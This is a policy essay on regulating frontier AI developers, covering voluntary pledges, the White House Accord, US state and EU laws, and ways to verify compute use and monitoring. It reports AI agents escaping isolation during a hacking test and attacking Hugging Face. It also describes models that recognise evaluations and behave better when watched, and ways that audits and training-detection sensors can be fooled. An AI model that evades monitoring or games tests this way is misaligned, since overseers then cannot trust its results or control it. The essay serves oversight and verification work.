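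These measures do more to limit how much Anthropic speeds up than to slow its development. On the day of the listing, Amodei compared the company to a driver who used to go 60 miles an hour, could now go 200 and has chosen 90, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). That driver is still going 50% faster than before.

Restraint has also cost Anthropic money in less visible ways. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed ways the company seemed to be abandoning its principles. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei responded by citing the company's strict filtering of biology questions, its delay of the Mythos model and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, agrees that these decisions were expensive.

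### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon had joined the 2023 commitments but did not sign the Accord. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, each company agreed to:

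- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways
- give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems
- have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the same controls
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the work and receive the auditors' reports

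The Accord is one page long and created no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). He also described the approach as "self-policing", according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

The Accord improves on the promises of 2023 by asking for outside auditors and board committees. It also covers training, so it applies to the kind of work that led to the Hugging Face attack. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord establishes neither a common auditor nor a single method of testing. The companies will meet to set standards, so they will write the rules that auditors use to judge them. The only penalty for ignoring the Accord is embarrassment, and nothing in the quoted text requires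 a company to publish its auditor's findings.

The first deadlines came from a meeting between administration officials and the signatories in early December, according to the White House's account in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have had their board committees review compliance by then. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but will find it much harder to tell whether the auditor had enough access to find problems. A government task force that Trump announced on 4 October is also due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days.

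### Rules that adapt and rules that bind

Supporters of voluntary rules stress that companies can improve them quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and legislatures cannot work at that speed. A law passed in 2023 might have fixed in place tests that were useless by 2026. Some of Anthropic's changes made the policy stricter, such as one in April that gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The company's share prospectus also discusses possible policy updates to keep people in control of model development, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*.

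Voluntary rules can also become a basis for law. The companies that signed the 2023 commitments said they would follow them until regulation covered the same issues, and the Accord states that it "may make sense to codify these steps". Lawmakers who can see several companies' frameworks can borrow what works. Some states now require large developers by law to publish a framework.

A company that can quickly improve a rule can also quickly relax it, and the pressure to do so is strongest when following the rule would mean giving something up. Anthropic has made both kinds of change. It publishes every version with a list of differences, so outsiders can see what has changed and argue about it. Publicity gives a company reason to hesitate before relaxing a rule, but Anthropic still dropped its pledge to pause.

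Anthropic itself does not think voluntary rules are enough. It writes in its current policy that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for their models' safety, and whether that case is adequate. When Amodei announced the delay in November, he called for a slowdown in which no developer could train or deploy models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Until February, Anthropic had promised to follow almost exactly this restriction itself.

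## Laws that bind developers

A legislature can hold a developer and its rivals to the same safety rule, even if the developer would rather drop it. The legislature first has to decide whether the rule covers AI models with certain properties, particular uses of AI, or the companies that develop AI.

### Models, uses or companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for regulating companies rather than individual models. Their main example of model-based regulation is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or basic calculations. This threshold was a rough proxy meant to capture the generation of models after GPT-4, and no research suggested that models become dangerous at that point.

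OpenAI's o1 models, released that same month, showed how quickly such a proxy can become outdated. The small version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but OpenAI had almost certainly trained it with too little computing power for the bill to apply. The o1 models also gave better answers when they had more time to reason, an improvement that a count of training operations doesn't measure.

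The count of computing power is hard to define. Lawmakers would have to decide whether it includes failed training runs or the computing power used to generate training data, and how to treat a small model whose design came from a larger one. Each state might answer differently, and developers would have a reason to stay just below the threshold. A law could instead apply to any model with a dangerous property, such as a tendency to deceive, but then a developer could avoid the law by not looking for that property.

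Some dangers also depend on how a company combines its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether hundreds of small models working together are safer than one large model just because each took less computing power to train. A year later, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Regulating how AI is used has different problems. Under a Texas bill, HB 1709, a business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm chose who saw the advertisement. The bill would have burdened a vast number of harmless uses but done little about a model that learned during training to deceive people, since its users could not detect that it had.

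Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a law covering companies that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plan to in the current one. Lawmakers could choose a different amount or count only spending on computing power. A company's budget changes more slowly than its technology, and legislators without technical training can understand it.

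Supporters of regulating AI companies as a whole, rather than model by model, compare them to banks. Regulators supervise the whole bank because a failure inside it can make a safe product dangerous overnight. They can approve a drug once, by contrast, because a pill does not become riskier after it leaves the factory. An AI company could likewise report at regular intervals on new capabilities in any of its models, and also whenever it made a major decision. This would avoid the need to decide what counts as a "new" model.

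Computing thresholds still have advantages. A developer can estimate the computing power a training run will need before it starts, so it knows whether the law will apply. The threshold also covers a powerful model no matter who builds it. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws often rely on proxies, but object to this one because they expect it to get worse. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint for federal law, keeps the 10²⁶ threshold but would have a regulator review it regularly and eventually replace it with a test of capabilities.

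The most serious weakness of a spending threshold is that it misses small firms. If training gets cheap enough, a company with a modest budget might build a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer for dangerous AI behind the frontier. They reply only that the leading companies would still create distinct risks that need their own rules.

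They are less worried about companies restructuring to escape the law, for instance by splitting their research among subsidiaries that each spend less than $1 billion. Banking and labour law already have tests for treating connected firms as one. With so few companies at the frontier, a sudden reorganisation would also be easy to notice.

### The four laws

California, New York and Illinois all combine a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. Their strictest duties apply to a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. The states also count the revenue of affiliated companies, which blocks the simplest kind of restructuring to avoid these duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a combination like this could be a sensible intermediate step.

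But a company can spend heavily on AI without earning much. Safe Superintelligence, with no early products to sell, could train very large models for years without reaching $500 million in revenue. A test based on spending might cover it.

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 in July.

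The European Union's AI Act is much broader, but one part of it deals with general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to pose this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

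The table draws on the text of SB 53 in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), the amended RAISE Act published by the New York State Senate (2026), the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and the EU's Act and Code.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The same | The same | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
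| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same | The same, plus a redacted copy of the yearly audit | Under the Code, summaries of the framework and model reports where these help to reduce risk. The full versions go to the EU's AI Office |
| How fast they must report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", which the Code sets at 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
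| Outside audit | No | No | Yes, every year | No, but the Code asks for outside testing of models, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the framework and audit duties from January 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

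All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Smaller companies that have trained a frontier model must report incidents too, but the main penalty clauses apply only to large developers.

The state laws were stronger in draft. Changes to California's SB 53 included cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a State Assembly analysis. New York made a similar cut, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that New York also dropped an outside audit requirement from earlier drafts. Illinois then became the first state to require such an audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues,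 2026).

New York's law may prove the most adaptable because it creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can write further rules and consider new reporting requirements without going back to the legislature. Large developers fund the office, and from 2027 they must also file a statement naming their main owners before they can develop or operate a frontier model in New York.

The state laws cover some internal deployment. A large developer's framework must explain how it manages the risks of using its own models, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of those risks, normally every three months. Developers can set a different schedule in California, but need the state's agreement to do so in New York and Illinois. The summaries are confidential, though an earlier version of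 SB 53 would have required companies to publish the assessments.

The EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a prototype that a company never means to sell may fall largely outside the law.

### A duty to follow one's own rules

Under the state laws, a large developer must write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. This improves on voluntary promises because a company that skips a safeguard it promised in its framework breaks the law. A company also breaks the law if it makes a materially false statement about whether it is following its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

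None of the three states sets a minimum standard for the framework, however. The developer has to describe how it decides that a model is dangerous and how it responds, but it chooses both. Suppose one company promises to keep any model that can help with cyberattacks inside a sealed network, and fails to do so once. Another promises only to "consider appropriate safeguards" and does so briefly before every release. The first company has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, even if the second company's models are far more dangerous.

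A developer can also change its framework, but it must publish the new version and explain any important change within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and the law's text did not require Anthropic to keep the pledge. The duty to comply may encourage companies to make vaguer promises, since they can be fined only for breaking promises they have made.

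Illinois' audit has the same limit. The auditor must say whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and must assess the developer's internal controls, but does not have to judge whether the framework is good enough. ARI distinguishes checks of compliance from checks of adequacy and wants the federal government to do both. Under its blueprint, private certifiers could eventually help check compliance, but only the government could judge adequacy.

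The EU comes closest to requiring adequate safety. Its AI Act obliges developers to assess and reduce systemic risks and to have adequate cybersecurity. Under the Code, a company should go ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable. The company defines "acceptable" itself, but the European Commission can disagree and demand further safeguards, restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market. The American state laws give no official a comparable power over a model that its developer considers safe.

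### Which incidents count

A fast reporting deadline is useful only if the law covers the incident. All three states use nearly the same definition of a "critical safety incident", and most of it requires serious harm. Three of the four categories are:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
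- a catastrophic risk comes true, which means that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage

The Hugging Face attack fits none of these categories, because it caused no reported injuries and no reported damage on that scale. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its own developer to evade controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It excludes behaviour in tests designed to provoke such deception. A lawyer could argue that the incident was reportable because OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation and used an improvised message board, and because ExploitGym was designed to test hacking rather than deception of OpenAI. A lawyer could also argue that the agents exploited weaknesses without deceiving anyone.

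This doubt is odd in a law about out-of-control AI. It arises partly because California narrowed some of the categories, while SB 53 was still a bill, to incidents that actually cause harm. Narrow categories spare companies from reporting every minor failure, but officials may not hear about a near miss. The EU's Code lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately, so an attack like this one would fit its definition more easily if the model was covered. The Code gives companies five days to report such breaches.

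These laws have so far seen little enforcement by which to judge them. New York's and Illinois' laws do not take effect until 2027, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August. The most prominent action so far by an official who enforces one of the four laws is the California attorney general's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

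### Federal proposals and the fight over state law

Congress has not passed a law of this kind. The leading bill in the House of Representatives is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill was still in committee in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

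A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to let the Department of Energy test, before release, any system that crosses a computing threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The government would judge these systems, but a test before release would still come too late to prevent harm caused during internal use.

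ARI's blueprint goes further than either bill seems to. It would cover companies that have trained a model above the 10²⁶ threshold and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year, and would apply to internal use as well as public releases. It has several parts that the state laws lack:

- A federal regulator would set minimum standards for every framework. It could raise them in each review but could not accept a lower margin of safety than before.
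- Government examiners would test models and inspect each company's safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve continuously supervises the largest banks.
- Developers would report every quarter on how far AI had automated their own research, and within four business days of any material change.
- Senior officials could order a company to stop training, using or releasing a dangerous model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm, present or imminent.

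This plan depends on the government hiring enough people who understand frontier models well enough to overrule the companies' own experts. ARI calls for dedicated funding and hiring powers. The law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal AI law, according to ARI. Developers have good reasons to want such a law. A law that binds every rival removes the careful company's disadvantage in the earlier payoff example, and a federal law could also replace different state rules with one set. ARI accepts that developers know the technology best and should advise on the standards, but it thinks they should not write them.

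The most contested question is whether a federal law should override, or "preempt", state laws. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a wider draft, the Great American AI Act, that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. That draft proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, objected that the draft did not justify stopping states from passing their own safeguards.

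Supporters of a single national law worry about a patchwork of state rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that two states could adopt the same computing threshold but count the operations differently, so the law would cover a model in one state but not in the other. Complying with fifty sets of rules would also be easier for a giant company than for a new competitor.

The three state laws are fairly uniform so far, sharing most of their definitions and much of their wording. A company that reports incidents within 72 hours and hires an auditor will meet the strictest reporting and audit requirements among them. All three allow the state to accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own, though Illinois can do so only if the rule also requires equivalent outside audits.

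States also acted when Congress had not. When Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, he said Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but had been unwilling, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). If Congress replaced state laws with weak federal duties, developers could have fewer obligations than they do now.

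Congress could also set minimum rules and let states adopt stricter ones, as ARI proposes. A company that met the federal rules would automatically satisfy any state rule that was no stricter. Developers who want one set of rules would get only part of what they asked for, but a state could respond to a new danger without waiting for Congress.

### Whether the fines are large enough

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if

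*p × F > G*

where *p* is the chance of having to pay the fine, *F* is its size and *G* is what the company gains by breaking the law. If a company has a one in four chance of paying a $40 million fine, the expected cost is $10 million, and it still profits from a violation worth $11 million.

A developer with a revenue run rate of $40 billion a year takes in about $76,000 a minute. Suppose it could earn an extra $100 million (an invented figure) by skipping a month of promised safety tests.

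| Maximum fine | Time needed to earn it | Chance of paying that would deter the company |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California, or a first violation in New York or Illinois) | 13 minutes | None is high enough |
| $3 million (a later violation in New York or Illinois) | 39 minutes | None is high enough |
| $10 million (the earlier version of SB 53) | 2 hours 11 minutes | None is high enough |
| $1.2 billion (3% of $40 billion, under the EU's Act) | 11 days | More than 8.3% |

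Even if the company were certain to be caught, a single fine under any of the state laws would cost it far less than it gained. New York has a separate penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file an ownership statement, but this company would earn $1,000 in less than a second.

A run rate is an unaudited figure, usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, while the EU bases its maximum fine on turnover in the previous financial year. If this company had earned only $20 billion that year, the maximum fine would be $600 million, and the chance of paying it would have to exceed 16.7%.

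The state fines apply to each violation, so a company that broke its framework in many separate ways could also owe much more than $1 million. At that rate, though, it would take more than a hundred violations for the fines to outweigh a gain of $100 million. A public finding that the company had broken the law might cost it more than the fines, by driving away customers or helping someone who sued it later. These losses are hard to predict and, like the fines, depend on someone discovering the violation.

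In the three states, only each state's attorney general can seek the main penalties, so *p* includes the chance that officials find out, decide to sue and win. Few outsiders would notice if a company skipped a test on a model it used only internally. If the company had a 5% chance of paying, even the EU's $1.2 billion fine would cost an expected $60 million, and skipping the tests would still be profitable.

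## What can be verified about a developer's conduct

Some violations are much easier to discover than others. Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety framework, but confirming that it has no secret project would require accounting for every chip it could have used. The table ranks seven kinds of claim from easiest to hardest to check.

| Claim | What would settle it | Who holds the evidence | How it could mislead |
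|---|---|---|---|
| The company published a document | Dated copies | Anyone who saved one | The document may be accurate but leave out what matters |
| Customers are getting a particular model | A fingerprint of the weights, tied to the answers customers receive | The developer and its cloud provider | The weights may match while the system prompt or filters differ |
| A training run used a certain amount of computing power | Records of which chips worked on it and for how long | The developer and its cloud provider | The total may leave out failed runs or models that produced training data |
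| The training data did or did not contain something | The data, with proof that it produced this model | The developer | The developer may show inspectors different data from what it used |
| Staff use a model only in approved ways | Complete logs of internal use | The developer | A reviewer may not recognise a breach, or someone may have edited the logs |
| Monitoring covers all internal use | A separate count of all use, to compare with the monitor's records | The developer, if anyone | Some use may be missing from both counts |
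| No undeclared project exists | An account of every chip the company could use | Developers, cloud providers, chipmakers and staff each hold part | A hidden run may pass as declared work or use unknown chips |

### Published documents and models on sale

A company can edit a web page without telling anyone, so the best evidence of what it published is a dated copy that someone else saved. Such a copy proves only what the company said and when. For example, outsiders could tell how late Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they could not tell from the card how well Google had run its tests.

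Customers cannot easily check which model a company is serving, because they receive answers and never hold the weights. They may notice that the answers have changed, but the cause could be a new system prompt rather than a new model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) discusses a cryptographic check. The developer publishes a commitment, which is a code that ties it to specific weights without revealing them, and then proves that those weights produced a given answer. The developer can reuse the commitment because the weights stay the same between requests, but each answer needs its own proof.

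*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes special hardware that would issue receipts for the work chips do. A receipt could show that the model answering customers is the one evaluators tested. Without such proof, a company could give evaluators a more cautious model than the one it sells.

### How much computing power a model took

A developer whose model is near the states' threshold of 10²⁶ operations has a reason to leave some operations out of its count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. According to the paper, this figure left out the cost of R1, a more powerful model that DeepSeek had used to teach V3.

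Casper and colleagues propose that developers count everything they spend on a project, including on abandoned versions and on producing training data. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, would let developers leave out abandoned versions and count only end-to-end training. Casper and colleagues consider this a loophole, because trying several versions and keeping the best is part of how developers make a good model.

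The rules would allow two main exemptions. Developers could leave out the cost of open models and data that they got free from others, since the true cost is often impossible to find. They could also leave out work intended only to reduce risks to society, so that the rules did not discourage safety testing. Companies could abuse both exemptions. A company might release a half-trained model openly and then treat it as free, so regulators could count the cost of anything it had released in, say, the previous six months. It might also label ordinary improvements as safety work, so it would have to justify each exemption and estimate in an itemised report that an auditor could check.

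Casper and colleagues also want separate thresholds for cost and computing power. Data written by people costs a lot but takes little computing, while machine-generated data costs little but takes a lot. If there were only one limit, a developer could choose whichever kind of data kept it below that limit. These rules would define what a developer's figure means, but an auditor would still need the chip records to check whether the figure is true.

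### What went into a model

A developer can make its training records hard to alter. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes signed records that identify the data, code, settings and equipment used in a training run and link them to the exact file the run produced. A customer or auditor who has the file can confirm that the records belong to that file. But a signature can't show that the records were true when the developer signed them.

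Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out a way to test such records against the chips themselves, and later proposals have built on it. It would work like this:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip saves a copy of the part of the model that the chip is holding, and stores a fingerprint of that copy. If the timing were predictable, the developer could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.
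2. The developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. For each saved copy, the developer must produce a transcript that explains it. Inspectors check that the training described would have led to those weights.
4. Inspectors also examine a random sample of chips, to confirm that the developer still has them, that the logs match and that nobody has tampered with the logging.
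5. Governments track chips from the factory, so that the developer can't keep some of them out of the sample.

The third step is the least certain. Inspectors would have to repeat parts of a frontier training run, because repeating all of it would cost as much as the original, and small differences between machines mean that the result would probably not match exactly. Shavit thought it plausible that tests could expose a forged transcript, but left this as a problem for researchers to solve. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still listed it as open.

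A genuine transcript would show which data the developer used. Someone would still have to judge whether that data was harmful, and the experiments with planted loyalties suggest that reviewers can miss a lot. Developers also have good reasons to keep their data and methods secret. Apollo Research proposes that an independent body study the sensitive records and publish only its conclusion, though the public would then have to trust that body instead of the developer.

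### Internal use and gaps in monitoring

An auditor can't read every log of internal use, but a random sample can reveal a lot. Suppose that 1% of logged runs break a rule. The chance that *n* randomly chosen runs include at least one breach is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If 1% of a developer's runs contain a breach, an auditor who checks 100 runs at random has a 63% chance of finding at least one breach, and checking 300 raises the chance to 95%. These figures assume that the auditor chooses the runs, since a company could leave out those with breaches, and that the auditor recognises every breach in the sample. If the auditor notices only half of them, the chance for 300 runs falls to 78%.

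Sampling works much less well for rare events. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched all of roughly 141,000 test transcripts and found four serious incidents. If each incident had appeared in a single transcript, a random sample of 300 would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of them. An auditor looking for rare incidents would also have to search the whole collection.

Sampling a company's log cannot reveal runs that are missing from it. A company with 10,000 logged runs and 50 unlogged ones could pass a perfect inspection of all 10,000, and the worst conduct is the most likely to go unlogged.

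Checking that monitoring is complete is harder than checking what it has recorded. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI said in 2026 that less than 0.1% of the traffic from its internal coding agents was outside its monitoring. In standard set-ups, the monitor processes the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, and passes only suspicious cases to people. If the figure is right, coverage is very high, but the gap is mainly in custom and local set-ups, where unusual work is probably more common. The figure also covers only coding agents, whereas the attack on Hugging Face came from agents in a cybersecurity test.

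To check what percentage of a company's requests its monitor records, an auditor needs a total from another source, such as the number of requests the company's chips handled. If the chips handled 10 million requests and the monitor recorded 9.99 million, the gap is 0.1%. Neither count would include requests to a model running on a machine outside both systems. Outsiders can't make this comparison, but UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that these researchers now have near-employee access at Anthropic, so they are well placed to try.

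### Whether a large training run could stay hidden

Suppose a developer wants to train a model secretly with 10²⁶ operations. Each of its chips does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of the top speed that Shavit assumes for an Nvidia H100. The run would take

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

or about 2.9 million days of work for one chip. To finish in 100 days, the developer would need about 29,000 chips, some 15% of a cluster of 200,000. If it was willing to take a year, it would need only about 8,000, or 4%.

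A developer could disguise a training run in its records as a collection of small experiments, or as answering customers' questions. Compute accounting is meant to prevent this. The developer declares every job its chips have done over a given period, and an auditor checks that the jobs add up to all the computing the data centre could have done in that time, which would leave no capacity for undeclared work.

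The weakness is that the auditor must know how fast the chips were working. In 100 days the whole cluster could do about 6.9 × 10²⁶ useful operations. If the hidden run used 1 × 10²⁶, the declared work used the other 5.9 × 10²⁶. The developer could claim that all 200,000 chips had spent the whole time on the declared work, at 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second instead of 4 × 10¹⁴. Every hour would be accounted for, and the hidden run would look like ordinary inefficiency. To detect it, the auditor would need to estimate how fast each job should have run to within about 15%. Baker and colleagues list this kind of estimate as an unsolved problem.

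*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) discusses rerunning parts of declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. This would confirm that the jobs were real and might also show how fast they should have run. The paper also suggests dividing chips into small groups with slow connections between them. Chips training one large model must constantly exchange updates, so a training run spread over many such groups would be too slow. Dividing chips this way could work for those that a company says it uses only to serve customers, but not for those it openly uses for training, which need fast connections.

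Inspecting chips, as in Shavit's design, would be surprisingly effective against a run of this size. For a single inspection at the end of the run, his formula for the number of chips to examine reduces to

*s* = log(1 − *p*) ÷ log(1 − *uq*)

where *p* is the desired chance of catching the run, *u* is the share of chips it used and *q* is the chance that a chip in the run saved at least one copy of its weights. If chips save a copy every ten days on average, *q* is almost 1 after 100 days. With *u* at about 15%, inspectors who examined 20 random chips out of 200,000 would have a 95% chance of finding one that held weights the developer could not explain.

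A worldwide search would take much more work. Shavit estimated that catching a run of 10²⁵ operations anywhere among 10 million chips would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector could do 1,000 a year, that would require 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. But his paper only proposes a design, and the chips would need logging software that their owners could not disable. Hundreds of thousands of chips sold by 2023 might never have this software, and inspectors can't sample chips they don't know about.

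### What researchers have built and tested

Some evidence of how a developer uses its chips could come from sensors outside them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current while it did different kinds of work. Training was recognizable because the chip briefly draws less power at the end of each step, when it updates the model's weights. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for previously unseen models.

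They then disguised training in four ways and tested the software on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. For each of three disguises, it caught at least 99% of the hidden training. The fourth mixed small updates to part of a model with ordinary use, and the software caught this only 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that looked for the dip in power raised the rate to at least 98%.

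The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. If the same slowdowns applied to the hidden run in the example, it would need about 40,000 to 94,000 chips, or 20% to 47% of the cluster, to finish on time. A disguise that evades the sensor would therefore make the run much harder to hide in the accounts.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested software that learned what a chip's permitted work looked like and raised an alarm at anything else, so it didn't need examples of cheating. It caught all 188 complete episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

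The method depends on an honest recording of the permitted work, and an operator could corrupt that recording by training a model while the inspector was making it. In one of Kimpson's tests, the software set its alarm level from 340 five-second stretches of permitted work. When he added 18 stretches of training, the software stopped detecting one type of hidden training altogether. It raised no alarm on permitted work and still detected openly run training, so an inspector who tested it only on those two kinds of work would have thought it was working.

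Both experiments used a single chip, and Kimpson's used a tiny model. Neither tested whether a sensor could tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one, which is the case that matters most for a frontier developer, whose cluster is legitimately full of training. Developers also have a security reason to object to such sensors, since attackers have used similar measurements to work out the design and weights of models.

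Tools that check where chips are have come closer to everyday use. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method that researchers have demonstrated on H100 chips. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the delay limits how far away it can be. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 it would require some overseas cloud companies to use its own tool for verifying chips' identity and location, which already covers more than 100,000 chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make chipmakers track their advanced chips and report suspected diversions, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

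These measures target smuggling. They could help inspectors compile the list of chips to sample from, but they don't show what a chip is computing. Baker and colleagues concluded in 2025 that developers could probably evade most technical checks until researchers had built much better versions and tested them by trying to defeat them. They were writing mainly about treaties between rival states. A national regulator has an easier task because it can demand records and punish developers for falsifying them. Baker and colleagues considered whistleblowing programmes and staff interviews the most ready to use, because these need no new technology.

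### When a model recognises the test

Test results are usually the main evidence that a model is safe, and they can mislead even if the developer reports them honestly. In September 2015, for example, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software fully applied the pollution controls during the test and relaxed them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory measurements were accurate but did not reflect emissions in normal use. Researchers uncovered the problem by measuring emissions on the road.

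An AI model may also be able to tell when someone is testing it, an ability known as evaluation awareness. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to detect emissions tests, but a model can acquire this ability in training without anyone intending it. The test results may then mislead the developer as much as everyone else.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. Each model judged 746 records of AI at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Its score was the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best. The study did not include any model as recent as GPT-6 Astra, so today's models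 may well be better at this.

The exact scores depended on the wording of the questions and on which model had produced the records of real use. Li and colleagues also measured only whether a model could recognise a test when asked, and a model that can do this might still behave the same way in tests and real use.

Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test 1% to 2% of the time, while later experimental models did so 20.6% of the time. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed this awareness and decreased when they strengthened it. Models may notice a test without mentioning it, so counting mentions probably understates how often they notice.

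Passing a safety test can be much weaker evidence of safety if dangerous models recognise the test and behave well during it. To use invented numbers, suppose that one model in ten is dangerous, and that a test passes 99% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones. A model that passes then has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. Now suppose that dangerous models recognise the test 80% of the time and always pass when they do. They then pass 82% of the time overall, and a model that passes has about an 8% chance of being dangerous, only slightly below the original 10%.

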